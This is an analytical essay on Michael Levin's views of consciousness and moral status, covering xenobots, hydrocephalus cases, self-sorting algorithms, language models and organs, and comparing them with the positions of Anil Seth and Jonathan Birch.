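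In *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, Levin shows a xenobot swimming through a maze of still water. It takes a corner without hitting the wall, then turns round and goes back. Other xenobots push loose cells into piles, which mature into new xenobots that do the same if the experimenters supply more cells. Xenobots also switch on hundreds of genes that frog embryos of the same age do not, including some related to hearing. To see whether these genes made a difference, Levin's group put a speaker under the dish, and the xenobots reacted to the sound in ways that embryos don't.

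The sound experiment is more convincing because the gene data suggested a new ability and the researchers then tested for it. The maze clip is much weaker evidence, because a clump with uneven cilia might turn round by chance. Only repeated trials with different obstacles could show that it was trying to get anywhere.

Levin says in the same talk that he makes no claims about xenobots' intelligence, goals or consciousness, because "I don't think you can tell any of that from observations of behavior". In *My talk on consciousness at the Science of Consciousness 2023*, he had also ruled out "armchair claims" about what xenobots can learn or prefer.

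This caution seems to conflict with his case for organs, where problem-solving behaviour is one of the four grounds. He also speaks more boldly elsewhere in the talk, saying "I think they suffer" of beings that pursue goals in spaces we can't see, such as gene activity or body shape. The remarks are consistent if behaviour can make consciousness worth considering but never establish it, though "I think they suffer" would then be a hunch.

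### Whether simpler minds are less conscious

In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, Schleisman and Levin (2026) argue that the many people who expect AI systems to become conscious as they become more capable are confusing consciousness with cognitive complexity. They look only at human beings, whom they take to be conscious, and say that people's cognitive complexity varies enormously without any clear effect on their consciousness.

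Their first case is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote vividly about her experience. Another is a woman known as EG, who was born without a left temporal lobe, a region that normally handles much of language processing. She finished graduate school and learned Russian well enough to dream in it.

These cases show that consciousness can survive the loss of major senses or of an important part of the brain. But Keller and EG both had highly complex cognition, so their cases don't separate consciousness from cognitive complexity. That would require evidence from people whose cognition became much less complex without a similar loss of consciousness.

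The case of a 44-year-old tax professional with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, seems to fit the argument better. Schleisman and Levin say he had roughly 5% of a brain. They cite a McGill University web page rather than a clinical study, and they don't say how the figure was reached. Fluid can also squeeze tissue into less space without destroying all of it, so even with an accurate volume we would not know how many neurons he had lost.

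Schleisman and Levin then consider workers in an Amazon warehouse, who follow instructions from scanners on their wrists and fingers, against a countdown, and seldom talk to one another. An alien watching them might conclude that they had very simple minds. People with locked-in syndrome, who are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, show even more clearly why we shouldn't judge a mind by what someone happens to do. Both examples show that simple behaviour can hide a complex mind, but not that a simple mind can be fully conscious.

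The paper also mentions children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of the cerebral hemispheres missing. They would be much better evidence, since their cognition really is limited and many seem to respond with pleasure or distress. But they can't describe their experience, so we have to infer it from behaviour. Like everyone else in the paper, they also have brainstems. Schleisman and Levin concede that they know of nobody who has reached adulthood without one, and that consciousness may depend on the brainstem's monitoring of the body. That dependence would still count against the idea that consciousness requires language or reasoning, but it wouldn't suggest that a machine without a body to monitor could be conscious.

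The paper only partly fits TAME. A brainstem that keeps the body alive is pursuing goals, so consciousness could track goal-directed organisation rather than clever reasoning. This is compatible with TAME, in which a system's organisation determines its capacity for consciousness. But Schleisman and Levin also suggest that consciousness may be an "agentic 'force'" that uses whatever mechanisms it finds, and that engineers might have to "lasso" it where it already exists. This is much closer to Levin's later idea of ingression than to TAME, which does not posit a consciousness that exists outside the system.

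### Delayed gratification in a list of numbers

Levin's case for taking machines seriously relies heavily on a much simpler system, the sorting algorithm. In *Classical sorting algorithms as a model of morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied bubble sort and two other textbook methods for putting numbers in order. Normally one program inspects the list and moves the numbers, but the researchers gave each number its own rule instead. In the bubble-sort version, a number swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. They also made some numbers defective, so that they could not move properly, and built mixed lists in which different numbers followed different methods.

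Defects disrupted the sorting less when the numbers moved themselves than when ordinary programs sorted them. Sometimes a list became less well sorted as numbers moved around a defective one, then better sorted than before, which the researchers called delayed gratification. In lists that mixed sorting methods, numbers with the same method also tended to cluster for a while during the sorting, though no rule specified this.

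Levin compares the first result to the marshmallow test, in which a child gives up one treat now to get two later. A small example shows why the comparison needs care. Start with the list 3, 4, 1, 2 and swap neighbours that are in the wrong order:

| List | Neighbouring pairs in order | All pairs out of order |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 2 | 1 |
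| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |

The list gets worse before it gets better on the first measure, which counts only neighbouring pairs, but it improves at every step on the second, which counts every pair. "Delayed gratification" in this sense describes the shape of a curve, and whether the curve dips can depend on what the observer decides to count. A child in the marshmallow test finds waiting hard because they want the treat in front of them, whereas sorting the list involves no turning down of a reward or looking ahead.

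The experiment revealed behaviour that its designers had not written in and did not expect. Levin says that such behaviour is nowhere in the code. Clustering isn't written into any line of code, but the rules, the starting list and the order of moves together determine whether it happens. People often fail to foresee the consequences of simple rules, which is a good reason for humility about larger programs, but a surprising consequence need not be a sign of a mind.

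### Language models and living bodies

Levin extends the clustering result to language models. The researchers forced the numbers to be sorted, and the clustering happened alongside the sorting. He suggests that we may likewise be forcing language models to talk while any mind they have does something else. In *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness* he calls language a possible "red herring". He doubts that these systems have anything like a human mind, but he also doubts that a liver does.

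Levin argues that evolution keeps people's speech fairly well connected to their thoughts. Nobody knows how close that connection is in a language model, if there is a mind there at all. He points out that when a model denies having feelings, its makers trained it to do so. This is a sound reason to give the denial little weight, and it doesn't depend on the sorting study. A model's claim to be in pain deserves equal caution, since models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about pain.

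The same worry applies to one of Levin's own projects. He told Shanahan that his group is working on an AI interface that would let people ask the liver how it is doing. The interface might reveal a lot about the liver's physiology. But if it answered "I'm tired", the word "I" would come from the translator, and the answer would be no better evidence of experience than a language model's reports about itself.

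The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that computation doesn't explain consciousness. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), which takes the opposite view, names him among those who hold that consciousness requires a living organism. Seth's argument starts from the brain's role in keeping the body alive. A living body has to keep rebuilding itself and hold its temperature, chemistry and energy within limits, or it dies. The brain constantly predicts and regulates these conditions, and Seth thinks that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from this process. He also doubts that a brain's "software" can be separated from its living cells and run elsewhere. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulation of a brain might likewise have no experience.

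Levin challenges people who hold views like this to say what is special about the material, and asks why silicon can't support a mind if proteins can. He imagines a shiny metal visitor on wheels that lands on your lawn, says it has travelled for a thousand years to meet you and hands you a poem. Few people would feel entitled to turn it into a vacuum cleaner just because it contained no proteins.

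Seth can accept much of this, because his argument concerns what living things do more than what they contain. A metal visitor that had to keep itself going might qualify. But he still has to explain why staying alive should feel like anything, and Chalmers's question is as hard to answer for metabolism as for computation. Levin can also ask how much self-maintenance is enough. A robot that monitors its battery and replaces its worn parts does some of what a body does, and engineers could add the rest gradually.

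Levin and Seth disagree less about organs and xenobots than they appear to. The cells of both maintain themselves, which Seth thinks is necessary for consciousness, though he may not think it sufficient. Present-day language models do not meet this condition. Levin's four grounds for attributing consciousness also favour the liver over a language model. The liver shares our cellular machinery and ancestry, while the main evidence for a language model is its behaviour, and the most impressive part of that behaviour is the talk that Levin tells us to distrust.

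## What Levin thinks moral status depends on

A being has moral status if others owe it consideration for its own sake. People will have to decide how to treat xenobots and AI systems before anyone knows whether they feel anything. If moral status depends on consciousness, Levin's doubts about outside evidence of consciousness leave no firm basis for these decisions. If it depends on something observers can test, such as having goals, the decisions become easier. Levin often writes as though having goals were enough, but elsewhere he treats consciousness as relevant too.

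### Goals in place of brains

The ethics section of TAME, Levin's 2022 framework, discusses neural organoids, small clumps of brain cells that researchers grow in a dish. Levin observes that ethicists mostly ask whether an organoid is enough like a human brain to deserve protection. He finds this too narrow, because engineers will build minds with many other designs. He also rejects appearance and origin as guides to moral status. He instead proposes concern for agents with "preferences, goals, concerns, and cognitive capacity in very unfamiliar guises", a list that does not include experience.

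In *Ethics and the New Biology*, a lecture to undergraduates, Levin shows a video of a squirrel that seems to stage an accident and check whether people are watching. He says the squirrel obviously has intelligence, preferences and a theory of mind (some grasp of what others are thinking), and that we have to be kind to such creatures. One clip is weak evidence for a theory of mind. The example also can't show that these abilities are the reason to be kind to squirrels, because nearly everyone believes that squirrels feel pain too.

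TAME does not clearly separate goals from consciousness. In it, Levin suggests that acting ethically may require something like "Buddhist concern for all sentient beings", and he also ties consciousness to processes that use energy to reach goals. If everything with goals has some consciousness, a rule based on goals also picks out conscious beings. The paper separates moral status from brains, proteins and evolutionary history much more clearly than from experience.

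### Three thought experiments

Levin told Thought Economics about an imagined metal visitor on wheels that lands on your lawn with a poem, says it loves you and wants to discuss your future together. He said nobody has proper criteria for deciding whether we may dismantle it. The story makes it hard to believe that metal and wheels settle the matter, but the poem and the declaration of love suggest both intelligence and feeling. If we learned that the visitor could plan and write but had never enjoyed or minded anything, some people would still refuse to scrap it, while others would regret only the loss of a remarkable machine. Levin's example gives no way to decide between these views.

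In his second story, someone who will spend the rest of their life on Mars asks for a companion. A robot vacuum cleaner won't do, and a dog is better but not enough. The settler wants a human companion, yet on reflection doesn't care about a standard genome or natural organs. Levin suggests that they may really want someone with a cognitive light cone like their own and the same existential concerns. In his 2023 conference talk, he similarly suggests that "proof of humanity" certificates might need to show a capacity for compassion instead of human DNA.

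This argument is persuasive about friendship, but we have duties to many beings we would not choose as companions. The dog is not enough company for the settler, but it would still be wrong to hurt it. Many settlers would also feel cheated if they learned that their companion had never felt anything, however closely its goals matched theirs.

The third case is a neighbour, George, whose brain is partly digital. Nobody would remain his friend at 49% digital and drop him at 51%, which is a strong objection to any rule based on percentages. However, we begin the story confident that George is conscious, and nothing in it gives us reason to doubt that. If his implants preserved his conversation but gradually removed his ability to feel pleasure or pain, he would have lost something important, even if nobody could say exactly when.

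### Care as a measure of duty

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, including Levin, take the replacement further in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022). They imagine a spouse who receives an artificial kidney, then several other artificial organs, then part of an artificial brain and finally a whole one that works as before. They argue that our duties to this person can't depend on what the person is made of, how they originated or how well they solve particular problems, such as those in IQ tests. They suggest that these duties depend on how much Care the being can show towards others, either now or as a latent potential.

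They define stress as the gap between a system's current state and its optimal one, Care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and seek its relief. A simple agent works to relieve only its own stress. If its sensors also begin to register the states of others, it can work to relieve their stress too, and its range of care grows. The extreme case is the Bodhisattva, who in Buddhist tradition vows to achieve awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. The authors depict the Bodhisattva's range of care as unlimited, while the person's physical powers remain as limited as before.

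The paper uses "stress" to translate the Sanskrit *duḥkha*, more often rendered as "suffering". It defines stress as a gap between a system's current state and its target, so a thermostat in a cold room is under stress, although we have no reason to think it suffers. The translation gives that gap the moral importance of suffering without any argument that the gap feels like anything.

Another problem with measuring our duties by a being's ability to care for others is that a newborn cannot look after anyone. Most newborns have the latent potential to do so, but one with a fatal illness does not, nor does a person in the last stages of dementia, and most of us think we owe both a great deal. The paper's own account of Buddhism fits these cases better, because a Bodhisattva regards all individuals as equally worthy of care, whether or not they care about anyone else.

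The ability to care seems more relevant to what we can expect from a being than to what we owe it. Levin often discusses the two together. In Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he asks how to determine which of our creations have "true understanding, responsibility and moral worth". He also predicts that courts will have to recognise "enhanced capacity", so that a defendant with a brain implant and an IQ of 200 may be responsible for a harm that ordinary people could not have foreseen. The implant might well increase the defendant's blame, but it would not make an injury to them matter more than the same injury to anyone else.

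### Duties from a theory of consciousness

Levin connects moral status to consciousness most directly in Closer to Truth's *Levin’s Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary that he verified in July 2026. According to the summary, a good theory of consciousness would let us work out, from a scientific description of a system, how committed we ought to be to showing it compassion. We could use the theory to decide how hard to work to give the system a good life, whatever its material or origin, and what moral conduct to expect from it.

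He argues similarly in *Conversation 1 with Nora Belrose*, on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. Belrose, who leads interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued that harming a simulated pig differs from harming a real one, because a programmer can restore the program's earlier state and undo everything. Levin replied that if the pig had a painful experience, resetting the program would not change the fact that it had happened. His answer depends entirely on the experience and does not mention the pig's goals. In *Conversation of Michael Levin with Iain McGilchrist #2*, on the same podcast, he asks what a new mind's experience will be and immediately afterwards asks what we owe it.

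No scientific theory could establish moral duties by itself. Biologists might show that a crab feels pain when a cook boils it, but we would still need the moral premise that causing pain without good reason is wrong. That premise is easy to accept, though it is much harder to say how a crab's pain compares with a person's, and a description of the crab's nervous system would not settle that.

Levin may mean something less conventional. In the Sentientism podcast interview *Reductionism is well-named. It reduces what you can do*, he describes claims about minds as claims about how we intend to relate to a system, "an engineering interaction protocol". Calling something conscious might then be partly a claim about how to treat it. But the protocol that gives the most control need not be the kindest. A farmer could move pigs efficiently by frightening them. Levin points out in the interview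 that we all know pigs feel pain and factory-farm them anyway.

The two strands of his thinking fit together if goals and preferences are a working rule for judging moral status until a theory of consciousness exists. On this interpretation, which Levin doesn't spell out, experience is what ultimately matters and goals are the best testable sign of it. This would explain his answer about the simulated pig. But he doubts that third-person evidence can establish anything definitive about consciousness, and the theory he hopes for would have to rest on that evidence alone, so we might never be able to replace the working rule.

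### Goals without feeling

The philosopher Jonathan Birch starts from feeling. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) defines a sentient being as one capable of valenced experience, experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. He contrasts a ball flying across a field with the child chasing it, because physics describes the motion of both but only the child feels anything.

A homing missile is a harder case than the ball because it has a target and corrects its course. But if it feels nothing, missing the target isn't bad for it. People who base moral status on sentience conclude that a system with goals but no feelings has nothing to lose. Some would say the same of a conscious system whose experiences never feel good or bad. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised the possibility of AI systems that have experiences but are "literally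 emotionless robots". Levin's definition of consciousness covers any first-person experience, so he would need to say what, if anything, we owe such a system.

This objection leaves open the possibility that goals sometimes matter in themselves. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, reviewing Birch's book, report that many philosophers consider some kind of consciousness sufficient for moral status, but it could be sufficient without being necessary. One might think it wrong to wreck an agent's lifelong project if the agent understood and valued that project, even if the agent had never felt anything. But that argument is much weaker for a cell regulating its acidity.

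Belrose put a related objection to Levin. She said that if a being's worth depended on its ability to achieve goals, might would make right. Levin agreed, and said that intelligence and consciousness do not always go together, especially in engineered systems, though he found it hard to imagine a highly conscious system that could not solve any problems. His answer is sensible, but it makes problem-solving a poor measure of how much a being matters.

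In the Sentientism interview, Levin offers another defence by asking whether a paramecium, a single-celled organism, has even a small preference about what happens to it. To anyone who says no, he repeats his point that embryos develop gradually. But "preference" can mean either a tendency to seek something or a felt wish for it, and we can't tell from an embryo's development when the felt wish appears.

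Levin's argument is stronger when he discusses the consequences of misjudging moral status. He worries more about overlooked suffering than about misplaced sympathy, because people have so often used trivial differences to dismiss the pain of others. He cites studies showing that some groups still receive less anaesthesia in hospitals.

Birch shares this worry and cites Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after her brain and spinal cord became inflamed. Her carers assumed she was unconscious and did not explain her feeding tube to her. She later reported that having her mouth suctioned was painful and terrifying, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it. Her case supports Levin's caution, but it also shows the danger of relying on visible goals, because she could hardly show any.

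### How much a small mind counts

Levin allows for some degree of mind almost everywhere, so it is impossible to protect everything that has a mind in his sense. Even scrubbing your hands kills living cells. In his ethics lecture, he asks whether gradual biological and technological changes to present-day humans could reach a point where we can stop worrying about the resulting beings, and he leaves the question open. On the Sentientism podcast, he suggests that the cognitive light cone can help us decide how much moral concern to give beings that pursue goals and suffer when they don't reach them.

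A larger light cone makes more kinds of distress possible. A person can dread something that will happen next year, and a dog probably can't. But the size of a being's goals is a poor guide to how much it hurts when someone steps on its foot, so it would be a mistake to discount the dog's pain because the dog makes no long-term plans.

Small weights can also add up to absurd totals. Suppose one cell deserved a millionth of the concern we give a person. A tumour of one cubic centimetre contains roughly 100 million to a billion cells, so it would deserve as much concern as 100 to 1,000 people, and no surgeon could justify removing it. Levin could choose a far smaller weight or refuse to add up the weights of individual cells, but he has not given a rule for either. Software raises a similar problem. Belrose asked how to count identical copies of a program that might be conscious, and Levin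 said he needed to think more about it.

In practice, he ranks some interests above others. He defends experiments on animals because they may relieve enormous suffering, and he approves of the months of paperwork and the oversight by vets and ethicists that such experiments require. His position is defensible, but it depends on judgements about animals and patients that do not follow from the light cone.

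In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025), Birch tries to guide decisions without a universal scale. He proposes asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. For a system to be a sentience candidate, the evidence must show a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this, but further research could plausibly change that, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions.

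Birch counts all adult vertebrates, octopuses, many crabs and adult insects as candidates, and spiders and nematode worms as investigation priorities. Citizens' panels would then debate which precautions were proportionate by asking whether each was permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with their other commitments. Birch thinks it would be proportionate to ban boiling crabs alive without stunning them first.

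Birch's categories describe the state of the evidence, so he can draw a line between them without claiming that sentience begins at a sharp line. Levin's continuum is therefore no objection to Birch's approach. The panels would still have to weigh a crab's possible suffering against the burdens on people who catch and cook crabs. Birch gives them a procedure for doing this but doesn't say how much weight each should get.

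### A liver, a xenobot and a language model

If moral status depends on having goals, the liver has some moral claim on us, since it regulates blood sugar and regrows after injury. This usually changes little, because the liver's owner also wants it to stay healthy. After brain death, however, the owner no longer wants anything, but a ventilator can keep the liver working. *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) notes a consensus that a brain-dead human is not sentient, which implies that a working liver is not enough for sentience. Levin could reply that the consensus concerns the person and that the liver might have experiences of its own. But nobody knows what would feel good or bad to a liver, so it would also fail Birch's requirement that we can identify risks to its welfare.

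Under a goal-based rule, xenobots would deserve a little concern if further tests showed that they were pursuing something when they swim and gather loose cells. They have no neurons, and the evidence so far hardly amounts to a realistic possibility of sentience in Birch's sense. But Birch accepts sophisticated learning, attention, working memory and planning as evidence of sentience in animals. Levin's group is investigating what xenobots can learn and prefer, and strong results could make them at least an investigation priority. Birch would treat such results only as evidence of feeling, whereas under a purely goal-based rule a preference would count even if the xenobot felt nothing.

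The two approaches could differ most over language models. A model that finds its way around obstacles to finish a long task passes Levin's barrier test more clearly than a xenobot does. If moral status rose with the goals a system could reach, every improvement in the model would increase our duties to it. Levin would probably resist this conclusion. He told Belrose that he saw no reason yet to think these models' algorithms are highly goal-directed, and that researchers should also look for things the models do without anyone asking.

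Birch shares Levin's distrust of models' self-reports. He warns that a system may learn to produce whatever people treat as signs of sentience, and says we should discount any signs it may have learned this way. He would look inside the model for features that are important in theories of consciousness, such as a global workspace, and would treat the model as a sentience candidate if it had developed such a feature without its designers building it in. That model might have no goals of its own. A model that pursued goals nobody gave it but had none of these features would have a claim to moral status under a goal-based rule before it had one under Birch's.
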